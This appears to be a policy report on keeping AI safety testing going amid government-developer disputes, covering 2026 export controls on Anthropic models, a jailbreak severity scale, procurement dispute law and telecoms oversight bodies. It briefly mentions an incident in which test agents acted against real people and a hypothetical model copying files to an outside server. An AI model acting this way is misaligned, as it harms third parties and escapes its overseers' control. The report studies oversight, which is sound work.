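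For Fable 5, the interruption probably lasted until 1 July, when Anthropic restored the model worldwide. The date for Mythos 5 is less certain because Anthropic at first restored it only to selected US organisations. The UK AI Security Institute must have regained access before the end of August, because by then it had published a review of 122 test runs, 43 of which used Mythos 5. It reviewed the runs after a summer incident in which its agents acted against real people and organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the institute could test Mythos 5 even while the model was officially limited to US organisations.

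Other foreign bodies waited longer. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September. Chatham House argued that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis.

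UK AISI's access remained fragile after the controls ended. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that Anthropic released the model on 1 September without giving it to the institute beforehand, the first time it had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy allowed British testing once the Americans had finished, or officials applied it unevenly.

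*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House reversed course in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. UK AISI had been without this access for 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which also points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models. A British law could give it that power over companies within the law's reach, but an American developer that had received a US export order would then face contradictory demands from the two governments.

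CAISI, by contrast, became more involved. During the negotiations it tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards, and its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. This is Anthropic's wording and should carry less weight than a published CAISI assessment. If it is accurate, the Commerce Department had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own testers considered excellent. They may have reached that view only after 12 June, in which case the department acted before it had their advice.

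The order may also have slowed the repair, because it barred any foreign nationals on Anthropic's safeguards team from the model whose classifier they needed to improve. A narrower order could have cut off public access while letting them and UK AISI keep working.

### How the controls ended

The government first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a set of US companies and agencies. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models in another letter to Anthropic. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that this followed a Commerce review of the national security concerns.

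By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, which makes the product somewhat worse for legitimate users. Anthropic considered the flaw minor, but the change may have been justified to get the model back.

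Anthropic also announced four commitments to the US government:

- **Early access:** It will give designated agencies expanded access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's evaluators.
- **Information sharing:** It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that they can test them. It will also send them its threat intelligence reports before publication.
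- **Joint research:** It will set up teams to work on shared priorities and supply computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard:** It will work with officials and other companies towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers.

Anthropic had already spent nearly two years on pre-release testing with the government, and it said the commitments combined existing work with new proposals. It did not say which parts were new, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the controls.

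The list also contains no promises from the government. Anthropic agreed to tell officials about jailbreaks sooner and in more detail, but the government did not agree to any limit on using that information to justify another export order. Nor did it agree to send Anthropic written evidence or consult CAISI before issuing one.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of a common measure of severity. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, the company published a draft scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

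Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise the level if the sum understates the danger, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

Two invented cases illustrate the scale. In the mild one, a user talks a model into pointing out an old, well-known flaw in a shop's website, which free scanning tools also detect. In the severe one, someone posts a single prompt online that makes a model produce expert-level attacks on many kinds of system at the first attempt.

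| Criterion | What it measures | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0, because free tools do the same | 4, the top score, for expert-level output |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | Not scored | Top score, because it works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill a working attack takes | Not scored | Top score, because one prompt is enough |
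| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Not scored | Top score, because it is public |
| **Level** | | **CJS-0** | **CJS-4** |

If the finder of the severe jailbreak kept it confidential, its discoverability score would fall to zero and its provisional level might fall too. This is sensible, since a technique that criminals don't have is less urgent. Scoring jailbreaks this way also gives developers a reason to want private reports from researchers. Anthropic has opened a programme for these on HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws.

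Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would probably be rated CJS-0. That rating is less independent than it looks, because Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute and made the deciding factor capability gain, which its own defence had relied on. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still reasonable, because banning a model for something any rival model can do protects nobody.

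The scale addresses Sacks's worry less well. It grades what a technique can do now, but a jailbreak that is harmless today may be the first step towards a universal one. Assessors could raise the level of a finding that combines dangerously with other known jailbreaks, but that doesn't clearly cover a half-finished method that testers are still improving, such as UK AISI's. Anthropic and Commerce could also have used the same four criteria in June and reached different scores, and no level on the scale obliges the government to act or hold back.

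### Did pressure deepen cooperation or discourage it?

One reading is that the pressure worked, even though the government had no licensing law. According to Sacks, Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked. After less than three weeks of controls, it had improved the classifier, offered officials earlier access and promised to tell them about significant jailbreaks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were helping to write a common severity scale.

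The other reading is that firms learned that sharing a finding can get a product shut down. Amazon's report led to Anthropic losing, within days, a model that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing shortly before. Other developers could decide to give partners less access before launch, or to add contract terms that restrict whom testers may tell. They could also keep notifying the government but describe their findings as minor whenever possible.

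On about 25 June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This makes it less likely that the June order was simply another round in the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. OpenAI complied and avoided an export order, so other firms may have learned to accept government requests rather than to hide their findings. By August the government was also approving the lists of partners who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most sensitive models, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

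In August, Anthropic acknowledged that failures in its security controls and in its model's behaviour had contributed to UK AISI's testing incident. This was embarrassing to admit, which counts against the idea that the June export controls severely discouraged disclosure. But UK AISI had already disclosed the incident, so Anthropic could not have kept it secret by staying silent. A harder test is whether a developer will report a flaw that only it knows about.

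More notifications to the government would not prove that pressure had worked either, because the executive order of 2 June was already leading developers and agencies to work more closely, and better models give developers more to report. Firms could also report many trivial findings while withholding the worrying ones.

A better test would take serious jailbreaks that outsiders find independently and check whether the developer already knew about each one and had told the government. A rise in cases where the developer knew and said nothing would be strong evidence that the controls were discouraging disclosure. Officials could also have CAISI grade a sample of findings without seeing the developers' own scores. If developers' scores drifted lower than CAISI's after June, the developers would probably be playing down their findings to avoid another order. OpenAI and Google would be more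 informative subjects than Anthropic, because they watched the episode without having made Anthropic's commitments. It would also help to check contracts with outside testers, particularly for new clauses that stop a tester from going to the government before the developer has had time to respond.

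## Defence contractors: rules that keep work going during a dispute

The Pentagon and its suppliers often fight over money and delays while still depending on each other. When they disagree over a half-built submarine, the Pentagon can't easily switch builders and the builder can't easily find another customer. US procurement law therefore has rules for keeping work going during a dispute and for excluding a supplier fairly. It also requires suppliers to report certain bad news even when relations are poor. Some of these rules would suit AI testing, but very few apply to it as currently arranged.

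### The duty to keep working

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs most disagreements over federal contracts. A supplier that thinks the government owes it money or has misread the contract sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official with authority over the contract. For a claim above $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a date for the decision. The supplier can then appeal to a specialist board within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. If the officer misses the deadline, the law treats the claim as denied, so officials can't block an appeal by ignoring it.

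The standard disputes clause, in the Department of Energy's *Part 33* (2025), requires a supplier in a dispute with the government to "proceed diligently with performance of this contract" until the claim is resolved. If the supplier wins, the government pays what it owes with interest. This is tolerable because money can make up for most of the harm of working under protest.

The standard clause covers only claims "arising under" the contract, meaning those for which another clause in the contract provides a remedy. An agency can choose a stricter version that also covers claims "relating to" the contract, such as an allegation that the government broke it. The contracting officer must then consider financing the continued work.

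Suppose an AI developer's contract prohibits domestic surveillance, and the developer comes to believe that an agency is using its model for that. The developer may have grounds to stop supplying the model under the standard clause, but the stricter one would require it to continue while officials and courts decided the claim, possibly for years.

The stricter wording may soon become the standard. The Trump administration is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. In 2025 it released a revised part on disputes, which 15 agencies had adopted by the time the law firm Holland & Knight reviewed it. That revision kept both versions of the clause. But a rule proposed in June 2026 would require contractors to keep working during claims "arising under or relating to the contract", according to Hogan Lovells, another law firm. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking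 to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) notes that the proposals gave no date for final rules.

In either version, the duty binds only the supplier. The government can still terminate the contract for its own convenience, which leaves the supplier no work to continue. The duty also covers only "this contract", so it doesn't protect anything else the two sides do together.

Even a paid AI deal may fall outside these rules. Anthropic described its July 2025 Pentagon award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement. Congress exempted such agreements from most procurement law so that agencies could work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. A company with this type of agreement has a duty to keep working during a dispute only if the parties write one in.

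### The A-12: 23 years of litigation between partners

In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years behind schedule. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the Navy would pay their costs from then on. The Navy instead terminated the contract for default on 7 January 1991, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011).

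On 5 February the Navy demanded that the companies repay about $1.35 billion for work it had paid for but never accepted. The same day, it agreed to let them postpone repayment until a court ruled or the parties settled, according to GAO's *Need to Improve Internal Controls on Deferred Contractor Debts* (1992). (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.) GAO's *Deferment Actions Associated With the A-12 Aircraft* (1991) found the postponement reasonable because immediate repayment could have damaged a financially weak company that the military relied on for other major weapons. It also found that the Pentagon had not documented its analysis.

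The companies sued, arguing that the government already knew how to build stealth aircraft and had wrongly withheld that knowledge. To test this, the court needed evidence about two secret Air Force programmes. The government cleared ten members of the companies' legal team to see some of it, but witnesses twice revealed secrets that the lawyers were not authorised to know. The trial court ended that line of inquiry.

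In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that if state secrets prevent a court from judging a plausible defence, neither side can win on that part of the case. The ruling left the parties where they were on the day they sued, so the companies could keep the disputed $1.35 billion but could not recover the further $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them.

The parties settled in 2014, after five trials and three appeals. Each company gave the Navy about $200 million in goods or services, according to the Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, supplied three EA-18G aircraft as part of its share, and General Dynamics gave a credit on a destroyer it was building. The Navy was still buying from both companies 23 years after cancelling their aircraft.

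The contractors' other work continued because it was under separate contracts and the military needed it. The duty to proceed can't explain this, because termination had ended the A-12 work. Postponing the debt also helped, because it kept the largest sum in dispute from bankrupting a supplier before a court had ruled.

Separate contracts did not fully protect contractors. In 2002 the Pentagon said it would deduct the A-12 debt, by then $2.3 billion with interest, from payments on unrelated programmes. Flight International reported that these included Boeing's Super Hornet fighter and General Dynamics' Seawolf submarines. The money the government owed on those programmes gave it leverage. The companies asked a judge to block the plan.

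The case suggests that frequent dealings can keep a relationship going through a very bitter dispute, as long as each side needs what the other supplies. AI developers and the government depend on each other less evenly. A developer can earn most of its money from private customers, and the government can buy from several developers. Testing bodies need access to each developer's own models, but they rarely control the decisions that start a dispute.

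The state-secrets ruling could also cause problems for classified testing. Suppose government specialists test an invented model, Heron, and report that it is dangerously helpful with weapons design, and the government cancels a contract with Heron's developer because of that result. The developer thinks the test was flawed, but the evidence is secret. If a court followed the A-12 ruling, it might leave both sides with whatever they held when the case began. The testing body could then keep its results and its copy of Heron without safeguards, and the developer would have no way to challenge the finding. The ruling concerned money under a contract, so courts might not extend it this far. A testing agreement could settle the question in advance.

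### Excluding a supplier without punishing it

Suspension and debarment are the government's usual ways of excluding a supplier it no longer trusts. A suspension lasts while officials investigate or a court case runs, and a debarment generally lasts up to three years. Subpart 9.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation allows both only for the government's protection and "not for purposes of punishment".

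To debar a company, an agency must give it written notice with reasons and 30 days to respond. If the company raises a genuine dispute about important facts, and no court has already ruled on the misconduct, it can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. The agency official deciding the case can debar the company only if the evidence shows that the grounds for debarment are more likely true than not. Even then debarment is optional, and the official should consider whether the company reported the problem promptly, cooperated and fixed it. Many cases end in an administrative agreement, in which the company typically accepts reforms or monitoring and stays eligible for contracts.

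A company loses access to new contracts across the executive branch as soon as an agency *proposes* debarment, before any hearing. An agency head can make an exception only by giving compelling reasons in writing.

Agencies may continue existing contracts with an excluded contractor unless the agency head directs otherwise, and contracting staff, technical staff and lawyers should review the case before anyone terminates one. If this approach had governed Anthropic's exclusion in 2026, technical staff could have asked what would happen to the joint nuclear safeguards work before it stopped.

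Four technology trade associations made a broader version of this argument in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They said that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk was in effect debarring it without the safeguards of debarment. The government answered that it had neither debarred Anthropic nor barred it from its line of business. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, so an agency can exclude a supplier's product under the supply-chain statute without going through debarment.

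Debarment rules would also protect AI testing less well than they protect a half-built ship. An agency can let a debarred company finish existing work, but it needs compelling reasons to add new work or extend a contract. A shipyard can spend years on one order, whereas a testing body needs access to each new model, and officials could easily treat every one as new work. Testing would then continue on old models but stop on new ones, where it matters most.

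Debarment also applies outside procurement, to dealings such as grants, cooperative agreements and donation agreements. A developer's testing agreement might count as one of these, though the rules don't mention AI testing. If it did, debarment could cover the agreement even though the duty to proceed had never protected it.

### Reports that suppliers owe even during a quarrel

Federal suppliers must report certain misconduct even during a dispute with the government. A company risks suspension or debarment if one of its leaders knowingly fails to disclose credible evidence of fraud, bribery, false claims or significant overpayment connected with a contract. The duty lasts until three years after the final payment, so it can continue after the working relationship has ended.

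This duty gives companies a reason to report even to an official they distrust. They can be excluded from government contracts for staying silent, and a prompt report counts in their favour. But reporting does not give them immunity, and prosecutors can use what they reveal. That is probably right for fraud, which the public has a strong interest in punishing. A developer that reports an unexpected model failure, though, may have done nothing wrong, and others may need to hear about the failure quickly.

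The list of offences doesn't cover model failures, but an agency can debar a company for any other cause serious enough to affect its "present responsibility", meaning its current fitness to hold contracts. An official could try to use that provision against a developer whose model caused serious harm, and cite the developer's own report as evidence.

The Pentagon's rule on cyber incidents is closer to what AI reporting needs. A contractor that discovers an incident affecting protected defence information, or the systems that hold it, must report it within 72 hours. It must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that investigators can ask for them. Officials may not treat a report by itself as proof that the contractor's security was inadequate.

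That use limit is fairly weak, because officials can still investigate the contractor's security and rely on what they find. The rules protect the contractor's identifying and proprietary information from general release, but let the Pentagon share it for law enforcement, counterintelligence and other national security purposes. A developer in conflict with the government might find "national security purposes" alarmingly broad, particularly if the government has already called the developer a national security risk.

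Even so, a version of the limit would help with AI. An official who received the report of Heron copying files to an outside server could not conclude from that alone that its developer had been careless, and would have to examine the safeguards first.

Contractors and agencies share reports of defective parts more widely, using a database called the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) to warn one another about faulty or counterfeit components. Since 2019, many federal contracts have required suppliers to report a counterfeit or seriously defective common part within 60 days of learning of it, and to check the database for warnings that affect their own work. Congress protected contractors from civil liability for reporting counterfeit electronic parts if they had made a reasonable effort to establish the facts.

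One dispute would be unlikely to shut down GIDEP, because its members don't depend on any single relationship. If the Navy and a missile maker stop speaking, an aircraft company can still learn that it uses the same faulty chip as the missile maker. AI developers could benefit from a similar exchange when one jailbreak works on several companies' models.

A faulty chip is easier to describe safely than a flaw in an AI model, though. The chip has a part number and fails to meet a specification, and a warning about it seldom helps anyone cause harm. A model has no complete specification of correct behaviour, and a detailed warning about a jailbreak can teach people to use it, so an AI version of GIDEP would need stricter limits on who could read each report.

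### What a continuation clause would have to include

Most AI testing agreements are agreements to cooperate, usually without payment, rather than procurement contracts. NIST called its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. Such agreements have no contracting officer to decide a claim, and the disputes clause doesn't apply to them. If CAISI or a developer stops work during a dispute, the other side can't invoke a duty to proceed.

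Copying the standard clause into these agreements would stop the developer from walking away, but not the government, which in 2026 was often the side that interrupted the work. Interest payments would not help either, because money cannot make up for missing a dangerous capability that testers would have found before release.

A clause that suited testing might read as follows:

1. Testing, incident reporting and warnings under this agreement continue during any dispute between the developer and any part of the US government, including disputes about other matters.
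2. The developer keeps supplying the models, information and staff time it has promised. The testing body keeps testing and sharing its findings. Both duties cover models that the developer completes during the dispute.
3. A general order to stop buying or using the developer's products does not stop this work unless the order names the work and explains why it must stop.
4. Either party may pause a particular activity if continuing would break the law or create a serious danger. Someone with no role in the dispute must sign written reasons. The pause ends after 14 days unless that person renews it.
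5. Neither party may withhold tests, findings or warnings to gain an advantage, or present the other's continued cooperation as an admission.
6. Either party may end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Before it ends, they exchange all outstanding warnings, and the testing body returns or destroys its copies of the developer's models.

The first term is wider than even the stricter disputes clause, because a dispute over a military contract doesn't "relate to" a testing agreement with the Commerce Department. The second avoids the problem that debarment creates for new work. The fourth includes a time limit because officials can forget a temporary arrangement if nobody has to renew it, as happened with debts the Pentagon had postponed. When GAO examined 72 open files, 45 showed no activity for at least five years, and most of the disputes behind them had already ended.

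Under the clause, if the Pentagon banned Heron's developer halfway through testing, the specialists could still check whether the new filters had fixed the weakness they found. Without it, the developer might release Heron without knowing whether the filters worked.

The third term is the hardest to enforce. CAISI can't limit the president's authority or override a statute by signing an agreement with a company. The term could still guide agencies when an order was ambiguous, but a president could explicitly order testing to stop. Congress could give the term more force by writing the same exception into the supply-chain and debarment laws.

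A developer would also struggle to enforce the other terms. A court might not treat an unpaid memorandum as a binding contract, and the usual remedy for a broken government contract is money. The agency could pay for testing under an ordinary contract, but it could terminate that contract for convenience. The clause would mainly make interruption slower and more visible, since someone would have to sign a statement of the reason, which Congress or a court could later examine.

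Both sides have reasons to refuse it. A developer that believed officials were misusing its test results would have to keep cooperating for another 90 days, so it would probably first want strong limits on how they could use the results. Officials may dislike helping a company they consider a security threat, but if they think its model is dangerous, they have more reason to keep testing it.

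## Telecoms: standing bodies between hostile parties

A continuation clause works only if both parties honour it while they are in conflict. Governments have also tried giving security work to a standing body, an organisation with its own members and routines that can carry on whatever happens between the parties. There are three examples in telecoms, with very different results.

### Emergency planning during the AT&T break-up

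In 1974 the US Justice Department sued to break up AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system. AT&T's lawyers planned to contest the suit's legality, use delaying tactics and seek help from Congress, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history. Meanwhile the Defense Department depended on AT&T's network and would need it in a war.

AT&T settled in January 1982 and agreed to give up its local telephone companies at the start of 1984. Until then, officials who needed a damaged line restored in an emergency could usually call AT&T. After the break-up, a single military circuit might cross lines belonging to several companies, none of which would be responsible for all of it.

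President Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) in September 1982, more than a year before the AT&T break-up took effect. The White House's *Executive Order 12382* (1982) limited it to 30 members. The president appointed them from the chief executives of telecoms, aerospace and computing companies, according to the *NSTAC Special Edition* (2003). NSTAC's fact sheet *The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee* (2022) lists the break-up first among four reasons for creating the committee. Another was the government's growing reliance on commercial networks.

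NSTAC could only advise, so another body had to restore service in an emergency. In 1982 companies and officials designed a joint system for doing this, and in 1984 Reagan set up the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications to run it. NSTAC has called the centre a direct result of its own recommendation, but elsewhere it gives more credit to the joint design. The IT Law Wiki's *National Coordinating Center for Communications* describes company and government representatives working there together. If a flood cut a military circuit, they could work out whose line had failed and arrange the repair, even if the companies were competitors.

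Competitors that plan together may break competition law. NSTAC's review of its work (2004) includes correspondence from 1983 with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which had sued AT&T. The planners evidently consulted the division before the new centre opened.

These arrangements lasted. Presidents of both parties amended the order in 2003 and 2021 but kept the committee, and NSTAC (2023) marked its forty years of service. In 2000, the coordinating centre also began helping communications companies share information about threats.

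Even so, the case is weaker evidence for insulation than it appears. Reagan created NSTAC eight months after the settlement, so it never had to operate during the lawsuit. By then AT&T and the government had agreed on the break-up, and both wanted the telephones to keep working. NSTAC also didn't have to judge whether AT&T's equipment was safe. Its closest AI equivalent would be a group that plans how developers and officials should respond if someone steals a dangerous model. Such a plan is easier to agree on than a test that a model might fail.

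### The Huawei centre: a laboratory that the supplier paid for

Huawei, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest makers of telecoms equipment. In November 2010 it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre would examine Huawei's products for security flaws, and Huawei would own and pay for it. Priezkalns, a telecoms risk consultant, argues that Huawei accepted the scrutiny because it hoped to profit from countries like Britain.

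British officials had a lot of control over the centre, although Huawei owned it. The HCSEC Oversight Board supervised it from 2014, and the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) sets out the rules. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and telephone operators also had seats. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ decided if members disagreed. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior staff, and permanent employees needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Each year the government paid outside auditors to check that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering.

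Officials, operators and the centre agreed which products to evaluate, and the NCSC approved the list. Huawei then sent equipment and source code, the readable text that programmers write. The centre's staff, about 40 people, scanned the code with automated tools and also looked for weaknesses themselves. In 2019 they completed 42 evaluations of individual products and four of combinations of products, tested as an operator would use them.

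Network equipment runs a binary, which is source code translated into machine instructions. If the source code doesn't produce the binary in the network, inspectors have studied the wrong thing. The centre first tried to match the two in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's staff had been sending only part of the code. Even with complete code, Huawei's build process gave inconsistent results. By the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), Huawei could reliably rebuild only one product, and no British operator had installed that version. The centre had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019. AI testers face a similar problem, since a reassuring result for Heron means little if its developer releases a different version.

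When the centre found a flaw, it told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so that Huawei couldn't hear first and play down the problem. If a flaw was of national significance, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details until British networks were protected, as it did in 2019. Auditors found that three reports on minor issues had reached Huawei too soon that year, and the centre changed its software to prevent this from happening again.

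### What the reports found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) gave full assurance about Huawei's role in British networks. By 2018 the board could offer only "limited assurance", largely because it was hard to match source code to products. It also worried about old components, including another company's operating system that would soon lose mainstream support.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher, identifying "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) explains that the board did not attribute these defects to the Chinese state. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, and the board wanted proof that the spending was changing Huawei's products.

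In its 2020 report, which covered 2019, the board found only limited progress. The centre had discovered critical user-facing flaws in broadband equipment, and operators had to take "extraordinary action" to reduce the risk. Huawei fixed those flaws, but its fix added a command that could switch off other protections. The NCSC still blamed basic engineering failures, which any capable attacker might exploit, and didn't think the Chinese state was responsible.

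The NCSC attributed the rise in reported flaws in 2019 to the centre's increasing skill and to some particularly badly written components, so the increasingly bad reports do not necessarily mean that Huawei's products were getting worse. Britain also had no comparable arrangement with any other supplier, so the reports couldn't show whether Huawei's code was worse than its competitors'. An AI developer that gives testers unusually good access could likewise look less safe than a competitor whose models nobody has examined as closely.

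### Why Britain removed the equipment anyway

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which restricted the company's access to US technology, and later added Huawei's British subsidiary. The centre was part of that subsidiary, so the sanctions also covered the people checking Huawei's products. They had trouble obtaining some testing tools but still completed the year's evaluations.

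In January 2020 the NCSC advised operators that they could keep using limited amounts of Huawei equipment, as long as the centre's checks and other precautions continued. On 15 May the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei. Suppliers anywhere in the world now needed a US licence to send the company chips it had helped design, if making them relied on controlled US technology.

The NCSC concluded in its published analysis of the new rule that Huawei could no longer send affected equipment and designs to the centre. Officials found a legal solution, and on 1 November 2020 Huawei transferred the centre to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the US list. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) calls this the only option that would sustain the centre's work.

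Officials had no equivalent solution for the chips. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' processors, or try to develop chips and chipmaking tools without US technology. The NCSC expected either approach to produce less reliable equipment. The centre would then have to examine unfamiliar hardware that Huawei had built in a hurry, and the NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the results.

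On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It made this legally binding on 35 operators in October 2022, citing the effect of US sanctions on Huawei's supply chain (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). The oversight board had no input into the 2020 decisions and no power over what operators bought.

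The centre had succeeded at its technical job. It gave British officials and operators detailed knowledge of the equipment they depended on, and continued to while the United States was sanctioning its owner, Huawei. It also got problems fixed. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had repaired about half of the circuit boards that relied on the ageing operating system, and almost another quarter had reached the end of their supported life.

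But the centre could not settle whether Britain should trust a Chinese supplier. Inspectors can look for flaws in today's code, but they cannot tell what a government might order a company to put in a future update. Both sides of the international dispute could also use the same findings to support their case. Huawei (2019) claimed the 2019 report confirmed that its equipment had no "backdoors", or secret means of access. Skadden thought the report's technical detail strengthened US officials' concerns.

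Britain also had to predict what the United States would do. The NCSC argued for changing course partly because it thought Washington would probably keep revising its rules until they had the effect it wanted. Examining more code would not have made that prediction more certain.

Huawei's cooperation contributed to the case against its equipment. The NCSC doubted that Huawei could redesign its products safely, partly because of the poor engineering the evaluation centre had documented. The oversight board's terms of reference required confidentiality but did not limit how the findings could be used. I think this use was legitimate, because the centre existed to help officials manage this kind of risk.

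Huawei's ownership also exposed the centre to small problems. In December 2020 Huawei was late renewing the letter that gave the centre's director authority over its money and staff. Six of the nine hardware deliveries that year were late. A contractual matter linked to uncertainty about a new telecoms security law also limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. The board said the late deliveries had done no harm, but firmly objected to any limit on the NCSC's choice.

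The government has since closed the oversight board and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", even though Britain had not finished removing Huawei's equipment, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board: dismissed during an investigation

After a serious cyberattack, the government wants to know what went wrong, while the companies involved have legal and commercial reasons to say little. In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate such incidents and recommend improvements. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as an advisory body loosely modelled on the one that investigates plane crashes. Its members came from both government and industry.

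The board completed three reviews. The last, in April 2024, found that a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft had let hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email. The board had no power to demand evidence. It relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*).

In 2024 the board also began reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that had broken into US telecoms networks. It never finished the review. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the board and of all its other advisory committees. The department said it was cutting costs.

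The mass dismissal suggests that nobody singled out the Salt Typhoon review. But the board's design did not allow members to finish an investigation they had started, so a general change in policy was enough to end it. That May, four Democratic senators wrote that the review had been "effectively terminated" and called for an analysis of how each break-in had succeeded (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

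Some criticism of the old board was reasonable. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted the department to review the board's structure because it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. An industry member could plausibly have been investigating a customer or competitor. Troy Edgar, then the nominee for deputy homeland security secretary, said the board would return "at the right time", according to MeriTalk's *DHS Nominee Says Cyber Safety Review Board Will Be Reconstituted*.

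It had not returned by November 2026, and nothing had replaced it. That month Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA all had serious outages within six days. Officials said they had no evidence of an attack. The organisations mostly explained their own failures, and no federal agency published an account that examined the outages together.

Members of Congress have proposed two successors:

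- Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would create an independent board with the power to demand evidence. It would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI, according to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.
- The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers are also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents.

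Both bills were still in committee in November and will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then. Unlike the old board, Markey's board could obtain evidence from a company that refused to cooperate. However, companies may treat a board with that power as an opponent and have their lawyers answer its questions. Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies that share threat data, but the Act doesn't give anyone the job of investigating what went wrong.

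### What made these bodies durable or fragile

| | AT&T: committee and centre | Huawei evaluation centre | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive orders | Agreement between Huawei and Britain | Executive order |
| Money and people | Companies and government both supplied people | Huawei paid; Britain funded the audit | Homeland Security ran it, with members from government and industry |
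| Appointments | The president chose committee members | GCHQ led the choice of senior staff | Homeland Security could dismiss every member |
| Who needed it | The military and the telephone companies | Huawei and British operators | Mostly organisations outside the dispute |
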